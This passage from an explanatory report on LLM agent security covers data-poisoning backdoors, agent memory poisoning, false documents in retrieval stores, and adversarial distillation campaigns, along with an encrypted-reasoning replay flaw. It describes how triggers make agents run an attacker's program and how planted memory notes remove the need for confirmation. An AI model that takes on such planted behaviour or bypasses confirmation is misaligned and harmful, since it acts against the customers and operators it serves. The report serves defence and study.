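By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million weekly users, so a great many people could notice the flattery. Hardly anyone would notice a false claim about one small company, so the provider might not know there was a change to reverse.

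### Why 250 documents were enough

Ratings are used late in a model's development. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses text from across the web, where attackers can publish pages. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would become impractical as training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

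The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

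The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens in its standard run and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

This differs from the bank's intent classifier in the earlier example, where the share of planted messages determined how far the boundary moved. There, genuine messages pulled the average back. A trigger that no genuine text contains meets no such resistance. Suppose a classifier gives each word a weight, and each training example changes that weight by

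η(*y* − *p*)*x*

Here η is the step size, *y* is the correct label (0 or 1), *p* is the predicted probability, and *x* is 1 if the example contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. For a trigger word, *x* is 0 in every genuine example, so genuine examples don't change the word's weight, however many there are. Fifty planted examples therefore move the weight about as far in a large training set as in a small one.

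Phrases share weights in an LLM, so training on clean text can gradually weaken the poisoned association. Souly and colleagues saw this when they trained a poisoned model further on clean text. They also found that putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps to learn the trigger.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything does need to corrupt a certain proportion of its training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise was roughly *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* depended on the size of the model and how long it had trained. Adding clean text helps against this kind of attack because it teaches the same skills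 that the corrupted text damages.

The near-constant number also held in fine-tuning, with a more harmful goal. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the results for *n* training examples, of which *b* contained the trigger:

success rate = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

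For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit equally well. For an operator, adding more clean conversations to a fine-tuning set is a poor defence against a trigger.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

Gibberish is only a nuisance, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a behavior as complex as stealing data.

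Later training may also remove behaviour planted during pretraining. Souly and colleagues tested this with a different trigger, which made models switch from English to German. They then trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia-6.9B, poisoned during pretraining, the rate fell almost to zero. But this training targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a provider usually doesn't know what an attacker has planted.

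Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each and turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. Poisoned text in the pretraining data trained them to download and run an attacker's program when they met a trigger. All training after pretraining used clean data. The more effective trigger was a folder path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The table shows how often an agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

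| Model size | Company name in a path | Rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The figures look high because they count any success in 32 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure. Still, an agent that encounters the trigger many times gives the attacker a new chance each time, and the attacker needs only one success. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they scored the same as clean models on ordinary tests.

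The main experiment used 100 million tokens of poison, or 0.1% of the corpus, compared with about 420,000 tokens in the gibberish study. The largest model still issued the command occasionally when the share fell to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the size of the gibberish study's 250 documents. But all three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether this attack needs a fixed amount of poison or a fixed share of the corpus. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, but their largest is smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model in the gibberish study. It is reasonable to worry that the trend extends to today's leading models, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

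### Poison that looks clean

Several results suggest that operators can't reliably find bad examples by reading them or by having a classifier do so. The most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment were ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software fix, that stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. They worked better in most settings than imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could spot by their format.

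In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the reply in each poisoned fine-tuning example was just a word of agreement such as "Sure", yet the trained model went on to write harmful answers. A filter that looks for abuse would miss these examples because they contained no harmful text.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean examples can help the attacker. Some poisoned examples failed to plant a trigger on their own but succeeded when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the data doesn't show which feature of the input should produce that behaviour. Adding clean examples without the trigger shows that it is the trigger. Diluting a short burst of hostile messages in a month's data would still protect the bank's simple classifier, but a fine-tuned LLM may not get the same benefit.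 A better test would be to train a model on the whole mixture and examine its behaviour, although the tester would still have to guess the trigger.

### Memory that relaxes the rules

When an assistant has memory, a message can have a lasting effect on its behavior without any training. For example, a customer might tell an assistant to send one routine email without asking first. If the assistant saves this as "the user doesn't want confirmations", it may later send something important without asking.

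Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, studied such changes in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that keeps its memory and standing instructions in text files. They tested it on four models, with 350 conversations for each. Seventy were routine chats of 24 turns, and the other 280 were copies of these with one planted item added, such as a misleading web page or tool result. They ran each conversation three times and reset the files after every run.

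They scored the changes to each file *f* from 0 to 3 on three questions: did they weaken the need for permission (*A*), widen the use of tools (*T*), or let the agent act with fewer checks (*U*)? The Harm Score adds these up over all changed files:

HS = Σ *W*_f · (*A*_f + *T*_f + *U*_f)/3

The weight *W* is 3 for the main memory and instruction files, 2 for files about the user and the agent's identity, and 1 for short-term notes. A change to the main memory that scored 3, 0 and 3 would add 6 points.

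| | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax M2.7 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chats | 4.52 | 5.47 | 6.66 | 3.90 |
| Chats with a planted item (average) | 4.40 | 5.54 | 6.36 | 4.46 |

The planted items made little difference compared with routine chats, which scored slightly higher for two of the models. Xu and colleagues stress that the worst kind of planted item usually scored higher than the routine chats, but this comparison favours the planted items because it uses the highest of their four scores.

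GPT-5.4 wrote the routine chats around seven patterns, including the gradual erosion of confirmations, so they were less ordinary than their name suggests. When the researchers based 50 chats on real conversations from public collections, the scores were lower but still above zero. The score measures what the agent wrote in its files, not whether it later did anything harmful. Seven people judged 40 of the changes. The score flagged 87% of the changes that most of them considered risky, but it also often flagged changes that they considered minor.

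The researchers' defence, StateGuard, inspects the changes after each conversation and restores the old text where a change looks dangerous. In its strongest form, three language models vote on each change, for less than half a cent per conversation. This version reduced the average Harm Score to between 0.03 and 0.14 and missed 4–5% of risky changes. A filter for improbable wording missed at least 90%, because the risky notes were fluent.

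StateGuard also reversed 49–61% of the harmless changes, so the assistant would lose roughly half of what it should remember. A defence that erased every new note would get a Harm Score of zero, so the low scores mean little without the error rates. Xu and colleagues propose asking the user to confirm doubtful notes instead of deleting them. That is sensible for a personal assistant, but if several customers share a memory, the person confirming a note could be the attacker.

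### False documents in the retrieval store

A retrieval store can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. For example, a fraudster could post his own telephone number on a bank's public help forum as the line for lost cards. If the bank's agent searches the forum and relies on the post, it will give customers the wrong number, and a filter for hostile instructions will not flag the post.

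The attack works only if the search ranks the false text among the few passages it passes to the model, and the model then bases its answer on that text. *PoisonedRAG* (Wei Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with passages written in two parts, one to match the customer's question and the other to support a false answer. In the simplest version, the first part was the question itself. Adding five such passages per question to collections of millions of texts produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.

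As with triggers, the share of false text hardly affects whether the attack works. If the software passes on the five closest matches, ten million unrelated documents offer no more protection than ten thousand. Only documents that match the question better can displace the false ones, so an attacker can probably control the answer to an obscure question more easily than the answer to one the bank covers on a dozen official pages.

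The 90% figure comes from tests in which the attacker could add anything to the collection. If an operator's staff write every document, an attacker can't do this without stealing a staff account. A store that automatically imports reviews, forum posts or support tickets is much closer to the test conditions. Li and colleagues showed in their voice-agent tests that false entries in the company's own records carry a similar risk.

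### Provenance, rating limits and rollback

A provenance record lists where each document, rating or memory came from, when it arrived and which models were trained on it. It is most useful after somebody finds one false item, because staff can then find and remove everything else from the same source. In a retrieval store, the software can also use the record before it answers, for instance by taking telephone numbers and fees only from the operator's own pages. A record can't show whether a statement is true. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hillel and colleagues tested such records, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning.

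Provenance is much less helpful for web text. Most providers would trust Wikipedia, but Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that ends up in training sets, which is far more than 250 documents. An attacker can also spread other pages over many unrelated websites.

Limiting the number of ratings used from each account makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. If an attack needs 200 ratings and training uses at most five from each account, the attacker needs 40 accounts. The limit also reduces the influence of honest customers who rate often. Meta's method of discounting users who often disagree with everyone else would probably not help here, because nobody else has rated claims about an invented animal.

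The operator could also discard a rating when the praised reply repeats a sentence from the user's own message. This check would catch the simplest form of the random-choice trick, though rewording might get around it. The check would also discard ratings from people who had asked for a text to be corrected or shortened.

The safest way to handle memory is to limit what each note can affect. A note about a customer's preferred language can do little damage, but a note about permissions should have no effect, because the software can require confirmation for a payment whatever the memory file contains. Human or automatic review can then focus on the notes in between, so false alarms like those StateGuard produced would do less harm.

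Of these measures, only rollback has had a large real-world test, and OpenAI needed about a day to complete it after noticing the problem. An operator that rents its model may not be able to roll back, since the provider decides how long the old version stays available. For memory and documents, the operator can keep its own dated copies, but if it keeps each daily copy for 30 days and discovers a false note after 40, every remaining copy contains the note. Restoring an old copy also erases everything useful that the agent has saved since, so deleting individual items is better when the provenance record can identify them.

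Restoring a model does not remove the data that changed it. If the operator or provider leaves the hostile ratings or documents in the training set, the next version will learn from them again. It will also learn from any answers based on a false document that remain there. By then, such answers may have spread into customers' stored memories, support tickets and the conversations set aside for fine-tuning.

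## Distillation campaigns against LLM providers, 2023 to 2026

LLM providers have to watch for other companies training models on their models' output, as imitators did with BERT classifiers and translation systems. With LLMs, this kind of training is usually called distillation. The model that writes the text is the teacher, and the model trained on it is the student. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI and others offer customers tools for doing so. Providers call distillation adversarial when they have not authorised it.

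### Learning from text alone

A developer with full access to the teacher model can use more than its text, which is normally all an outsider sees. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, lists the teacher's internal probabilities and hidden states among the things that authorised distillation can use.

Let *p*(*v*) be the teacher's probability for token *v* at some point in a reply, and *q*(*v*) the student's. With full access, training lowers

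−Σ *p*(*v*) ln *q*(*v*)

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. An outsider who knows only that the teacher wrote token *y* can lower

−ln *q*(*y*)

Because the teacher picks each token *v* with probability *p*(*v*), the second quantity averages out to the first over many replies. If a teacher begins 70% of its replies to complaints with "Sorry" and 30% with "Thanks", an attacker sees only one of those words in a single reply but roughly the 70/30 split in a hundred. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes the attacker send more queries but doesn't stop the copying. Hiding confidence scores similarly did little to protect BERT classifiers.

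The teacher's reasoning is more useful for training a student than its answers alone. If a customer buys three shirts at $24 each and returns one, less a 10% restocking fee, the refund is $21.60. A student trained only on that figure could learn the right rule, or it could learn to refund 30% of the whole order, which also gives $21.60. A reasoning trace that calculates a fee of $2.40 and subtracts it from $24 rules out the wrong rule. Traces also show approaches that the teacher tried and abandoned, which a polished answer leaves out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore withhold the full reasoning of their leading models and show users at most a summary.

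### What the imitation models of 2023 learned

In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. Other groups trained models on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The results looked so good that some people expected cheap copies to catch up with the originals.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested how well student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters could imitate ChatGPT in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Crowdworkers rated the students' replies as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and coding, more imitation data closed little or none of the gap, while starting from a better base model helped much more. The students had learned ChatGPT's style, including its confident tone, but not the facts needed to justify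 that confidence. Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked much better than imitating it on everything.

Reasoning models made distillation more powerful. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples from R1. The training made the smaller models much better at mathematics, which showed that a model could learn problem-solving ability as well as style from another model's reasoning traces. DeepSeek owned R1, so this distillation was authorised.

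A developer can then improve the student with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems many times and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. This works only if some attempts succeed. A student that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If distillation raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that small models did best on mathematics when trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning. The traces used for distillation can be imperfect if they make correct solutions frequent enough for reinforcement learning to work.

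### The accusations of February to July 2026

American companies and commentators accused DeepSeek of copying OpenAI's models soon after R1 appeared. DeepSeek disputed this in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly. The same month, Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini models write out their reasoning.

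The most detailed accusation came from Anthropic on 23 February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that three Chinese developers had exchanged more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
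| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and, later, reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The campaigns averaged under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. A typical prompt, in Anthropic's example, asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which would not look suspicious on its own. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

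Some of the alleged activity went beyond collecting answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to score replies against a set of criteria, to guide another model's reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished reply, which produces a plausible trace that may not match the original reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

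Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It believes the developers used resellers that run large networks of accounts and mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", based on internet addresses, payment methods and details in the requests that matched the public profiles of Moonshot staff. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic's post does not include the records, so outsiders cannot check its reading of them.

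In April, a White House memo alleged a deliberate, industrial-scale Chinese distillation effort, according to ASIS International's report. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, running from 22 April to 5 June. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and denied having created it by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

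### Encrypted reasoning that another model could read

In August 2026, researchers showed that the providers' models had reasoning that was less well hidden than the providers believed. A provider that withholds reasoning may still need it later in the conversation. To avoid storing it, the provider encrypts it and sends it to the customer's software, which returns the encrypted block with the next request.

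The blocks were not tied to the conversation, account or even the model that had produced them. Researchers could therefore give a block from a leading model to a weaker one from the same provider and get the weaker model to write out the contents. They didn't need to break the encryption, because the provider's system decrypted the block. Snyk, one of the organisations involved, warns in its summary, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, that the flaw also made it possible to extract passwords and personal data from agents' logs and to hide malicious instructions inside a block.

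The researchers tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July and privately reported the flaw to the companies. The same attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the report, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The paper is dated 10 August.

That month the security company Xint found that the repair was incomplete, because OpenAI's feature for compressing long conversations could still carry one model's reasoning to another. OpenAI fixed this on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Xint demonstrated the leak but not distillation, because it did not train a model on what it recovered.

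### The US advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies alleged that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

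The timeline in the agencies' account of DeepSeek is impossible. The account lists 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and its general model V3. Two of them came out after that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025.

The problem is larger than those two entries. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before even Claude 3.7 came out. At most three of the 12 models, all from OpenAI, existed by then. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 later in 2025, and the agencies may have meant those versions. But the last R1 update came out in May, too early to have learned from GPT-5, and a V3 update that learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fall outside the stated period. The list also includes a "GPT-4 Nano", presumably GPT-4.1 nano.

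These errors make the list unreliable for working out which American model contributed to which Chinese one. They don't show that DeepSeek is innocent, because the agencies may have combined evidence from different periods under one date range.

The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run. Using its outputs requires no fraudulent account, so the model doesn't belong with the others.

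The claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' work is also hard to assess from the published figures. Anthropic attributed only about 1% of the 16 million exchanges, or about 150,000, to DeepSeek. That is small compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but 150,000 good reasoning examples would be a substantial addition to the 800,000 that DeepSeek used to teach its smaller models. Only the accused companies could supply the results needed to measure how much the copied data contributed, such as a comparison of the same model trained with and without it.

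China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

### Relayed customers and a July campaign

Later in September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. The Russian report *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (Хакер, 2026) adds that Moonshot allegedly kept some of these conversations to train its reasoning model.

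Tom's Hardware reports almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, so a per-account usage limit would not have caught them. The requests also came from real people with real questions, so they were more varied than invented training prompts usually are. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot replayed encrypted reasoning in new sessions to recover the full traces.

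If this is true, Moonshot wronged both Anthropic and its own customers, who believed they were dealing with Moonshot while their messages went to a different company in another country.

OpenAI published its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The activity began on 1 July with few requests and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent about 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. OpenAI found similar activity among more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. Some operators had tried the same trick of moving encrypted reasoning between conversations.

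The 16,000 requests are attempts, and OpenAI did not publish how many succeeded. It was unsure whether one group was behind them all, but attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this attribution.

Kimi K3 came out more than a week before the campaign's peak, so the requests made at the peak could have helped only a later model or an update. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to help train K3. Any such contribution must have come from the smaller number of requests in early July or from activity that OpenAI has not described.

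### OpenAI's figures from November

OpenAI claimed a large improvement in its defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. The company tested attacks that try to recover the model's reasoning about an earlier request and attacks that try to recover its reasoning about the current one.

| Target | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
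|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The percentages are average success rates across six attacking models. The attackers saw only what an outside customer would see and adapted to the replies, which makes this a more demanding test than a fixed list of prompts. However, OpenAI designed the attacks, ran them and counted the successes itself. Both the model and its safeguards changed between the two columns, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has started adding some of the new protections to GPT-6 Astra.

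A low success rate protects a provider more against distillation than against an attacker who wants a password, because distillation needs thousands of successes. Suppose an attacker wants 10,000 traces, each attempt takes one request, and he sends 8,000 requests a day, the average during the two-day peak in July. At a 54% success rate, he would finish in under three days. Against the new safeguards, he would do better to target current requests, but at a 0.9% success rate he would still need about 139 days. That gives the provider time to notice, although the attacker could find a method that OpenAI's attackers missed, as Xint did with compression.

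OpenAI trained the model to recognise attempts to extract its reasoning, and added classifiers that check incoming messages and the output. The output check includes the values the model passes to tools, where reasoning could otherwise leak without appearing in the reply. The API now ties encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and older models can't read reasoning from the new ones. OpenAI also takes action each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

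### How much full reasoning adds

To test whether hiding reasoning traces is worthwhile, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on an Astra-class teacher's work in programming and defensive security. One copy learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a user can see, while the other had the full traces. Both then received a little reinforcement learning. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese report from 日本時事新聞, gives the students' scores on two tests of cybersecurity skill. The token limit caps how much each student could write while working on a problem.

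| Stage | Test | Token limit | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation | ExploitBench | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| After distillation | SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | ExploitBench | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | ExploitBench | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |

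Training on full traces gave the student a clear advantage at the highest token limit. After reinforcement learning, that advantage disappeared at lower limits, where the student trained on summaries did better. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that full traces led only at the largest amount of computing tested. One possible reason is that a student trained on long traces learns to think at length and runs out of tokens before it finishes.

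OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The figures support this for an attacker who can run the student for a long time. They also show that an attacker can gain a lot without the traces. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the summary-trained student from 1.5% to 30.6%, a much larger gain than either student got from full traces.

The experiment may also underestimate what an attacker could do with summaries, because the student was trained on them unaltered. Javaheri and colleagues first had a small public model expand each summary into an approximate trace. The expanded traces had to contain useful steps, but they didn't have to match the hidden traces. The team tried this with the summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and a Gemini Flash model returned to customers. For comparison, they obtained full traces from the first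 two models with a version of the August attack.

After reinforcement learning, students trained on expanded summaries did about as well as those trained on full traces. In a separate test with a public teacher, students trained on expanded summaries did worse straight after distillation, but the gap on the harder mathematics tests almost vanished after reinforcement learning. All the students that received both distillation and reinforcement learning had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and every test was in mathematics. The researchers left an easier set of problems out of their main comparison, partly because expanded traces sometimes made students lose the ability to solve them. OpenAI's results, from a different field and at a far higher token limit, suggest that the gap may remain for harder work.

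### Making the output bad to learn from

Other defences leave the text readable but try to make it poor training data. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrains the last layer of the teacher so that its answers remain useful to people but mislead a student. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* has a language model reword the reasoning before customers see it. In its experiments, the rewording strongly affected students without reducing the teacher's performance, and it could also carry a watermark that identified copies with almost no false alarms.

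Both results may hold up less well in practice, because an attacker can keep training the student after distillation. According to Javaheri and colleagues, all earlier work they knew of, including DOGe, had tested students straight after distillation. They retested antidistillation sampling, a well-known defence that alters the teacher's choice of words to harm the student, after the student had also gone through reinforcement learning.

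The three strengths tested reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. A teacher that normally solves 80 problems out of 100 would solve 72, 56 and 11. All three made the student worse at first. After reinforcement learning, however, the students of the two less damaged teachers scored almost as well as a student of the unaltered teacher, and better than a student trained without distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, and it made the teacher too poor to sell.

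Javaheri and colleagues did not run this test on DOGe or on trace rewriting, so either might perform better. DOGe in particular does not depend on making the teacher much worse. But an attacker can have another model reword the answers before training on them, which could remove subtle patterns that depend on the exact wording and also threatens the watermark. A defence that removes information from the answers would be harder to undo, but a customer who wants a complete proof or a working program needs the same information as the attacker.

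### What the defences cost honest customers

The US agencies advise providers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the responses less useful to the attacker. Attackers' requests are rare, so even an accurate detector may flag more requests from honest customers than from attackers, as with the filter for nonsense queries to BERT models. Most of the altered responses would then go to honest customers.

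When a bank's agent quotes fees, giving a customer a subtly worse answer is more harmful than wrongly blocking them, because the customer may act on the answer. A blocked customer knows that something has gone wrong and can complain or try again. The agencies describe the distillers as using "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", so the distillers may be better than the bank's customers at spotting altered answers. Altering answers only for accounts with strong evidence of coordinated activity would reduce the harm, but the provider could simply close those accounts instead.

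Anthropic's newer safeguards block requests openly. The company announced on 12 October that a two-stage classifier and other measures had cut the amount of reasoning extracted on its own platform by a factor of 10 to more than 100. It says the safeguards wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but it charges for blocked requests. OpenAI's November report does not include a false-positive rate.

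OpenAI's safeguards also affect developers who never trigger a classifier. If an agent's software changes an earlier part of the conversation, the API discards the reasoning that followed, and the model may have to work it out again. This raises cost and delay and can make answers worse. Developers commonly save tokens by shortening old tool results or replacing past messages with a summary, and both now have this effect. They can avoid it by only adding to the history or by using OpenAI's own compression feature.

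Hiding a model's reasoning is a drawback for customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for these tokens and need to read them to notice when an agent is going wrong. A developer who can read the reasoning might stop an agent before it deletes something. O'Shei accepts that the reasoning isn't always reliable. A summary still gives some warning, but the provider decides what it contains.

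### Is it theft?

The providers object partly to how the distillers got access. Anthropic accuses them of using fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and evading its ban on sales to China. A company that spends heavily on developing a model has an obvious grievance if a competitor lies about who it is to get training data at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic also argues that distillation undermines US export controls on advanced chips, because it lets a company partly make up for having fewer chips.

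Distillation itself is an ordinary technique, as the Chinese Ministry of Commerce says. The provider still has its model afterwards, and the customer has paid for the answers unless the payment was also fraudulent. Critics also have little sympathy for companies that trained their own models on books and web pages without asking the authors. Of the four commercial models in the 2025 book experiments, two came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which now complain about distillation, and a third came from Google.

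Calling it theft also obscures the legal issues. US copyright law protects works by human authors, so a provider would struggle to claim copyright in text generated entirely by its model. Breach of contract is a more natural claim, but difficult to enforce against a company in another country that signed up under a false name. A provider might also claim that its model's hidden reasoning is a trade secret. US trade-secret law allows reverse engineering but not misrepresentation, so the false accounts could matter more than the copying. Fraud and breach of contract describe the allegations better than theft, and the case for either is strongest where a company hid its identity or extracted reasoning that the provider had withheld.

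Providers also cite safety, because a student model can learn what its teacher knows without learning to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's experiment suggests that even records of defensive security work can teach skills useful for attacks. Safety is a serious concern, but not the only reason for the restrictions. OpenAI's revised usage policy, in force since 20 November, prohibits customers from using its models to create training data, grade answers or select examples for a model meant to replace its own. According to 日本時事新聞, the ban depends on the new model's purpose, so a competitor would break it even if its model had excellent safeguards.

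OpenAI also wants stronger chip export controls and a law that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract model capabilities. Sanctions would require firmer public evidence than the September advisory provides, because a company can't properly answer a charge with impossible dates.

### What an operator should take from this

A specialised agent is easier to copy than a provider's general model, though there is less in it to copy. The 2023 experiments found that imitation works best on narrow tasks, and answering questions about a shop's returns is one. The agencies list "customer service dialogue functionality" among the skills that Alibaba allegedly took from American models. A rival could collect 10,000 ten-turn conversations from the shop's chatbot and train a small model to handle returns in much the same way. At the $0.0075 per turn used in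 earlier examples, those conversations would cost the shop $750.

The copy would probably learn the agent's tone, its usual questions and any policies it states. It would not get access to customer accounts, and its knowledge of prices would be out of date once they changed. An operator has little to fear from distillation if its agent is valuable because it can look up orders or arrange repairs. An operator that sells expert advice, such as tax guidance written by its own specialists, has more reason to require sign-in and limit how much each account can ask. Hiding the agent's reasoning helps such a firm only slightly if every answer has to explain the advice.

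The August flaw means that operators should store encrypted reasoning blocks as carefully as the conversations themselves, since an old block may contain a customer's details. Operators may have treated these blocks as harmless because nobody could read them. They should keep the blocks on their own servers and delete old ones they no longer need.

Operators also depend on the provider to distinguish their traffic from distillation. An agent sends the same system prompt thousands of times a day and asks for the same narrow skill, which is part of the pattern Anthropic looks for. An ordinary operator should be safe because it lacks the coordinated accounts that are also part of that pattern, but one that runs a separate account for each of several hundred shops might not be. Distillers could also use a poorly protected support bot as a relay, as token resellers do, and the provider would trace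 their requests to the operator's account.

Finally, an operator may itself be a distiller. Many companies use an LLM to label messages, then train a cheap intent classifier on the labels to avoid paying for the LLM on every message. OpenAI's policy might treat that classifier as a replacement for OpenAI's own model, so a company should get a clear answer in writing before it builds its support desk around one.

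## Telling hostile traffic from customers

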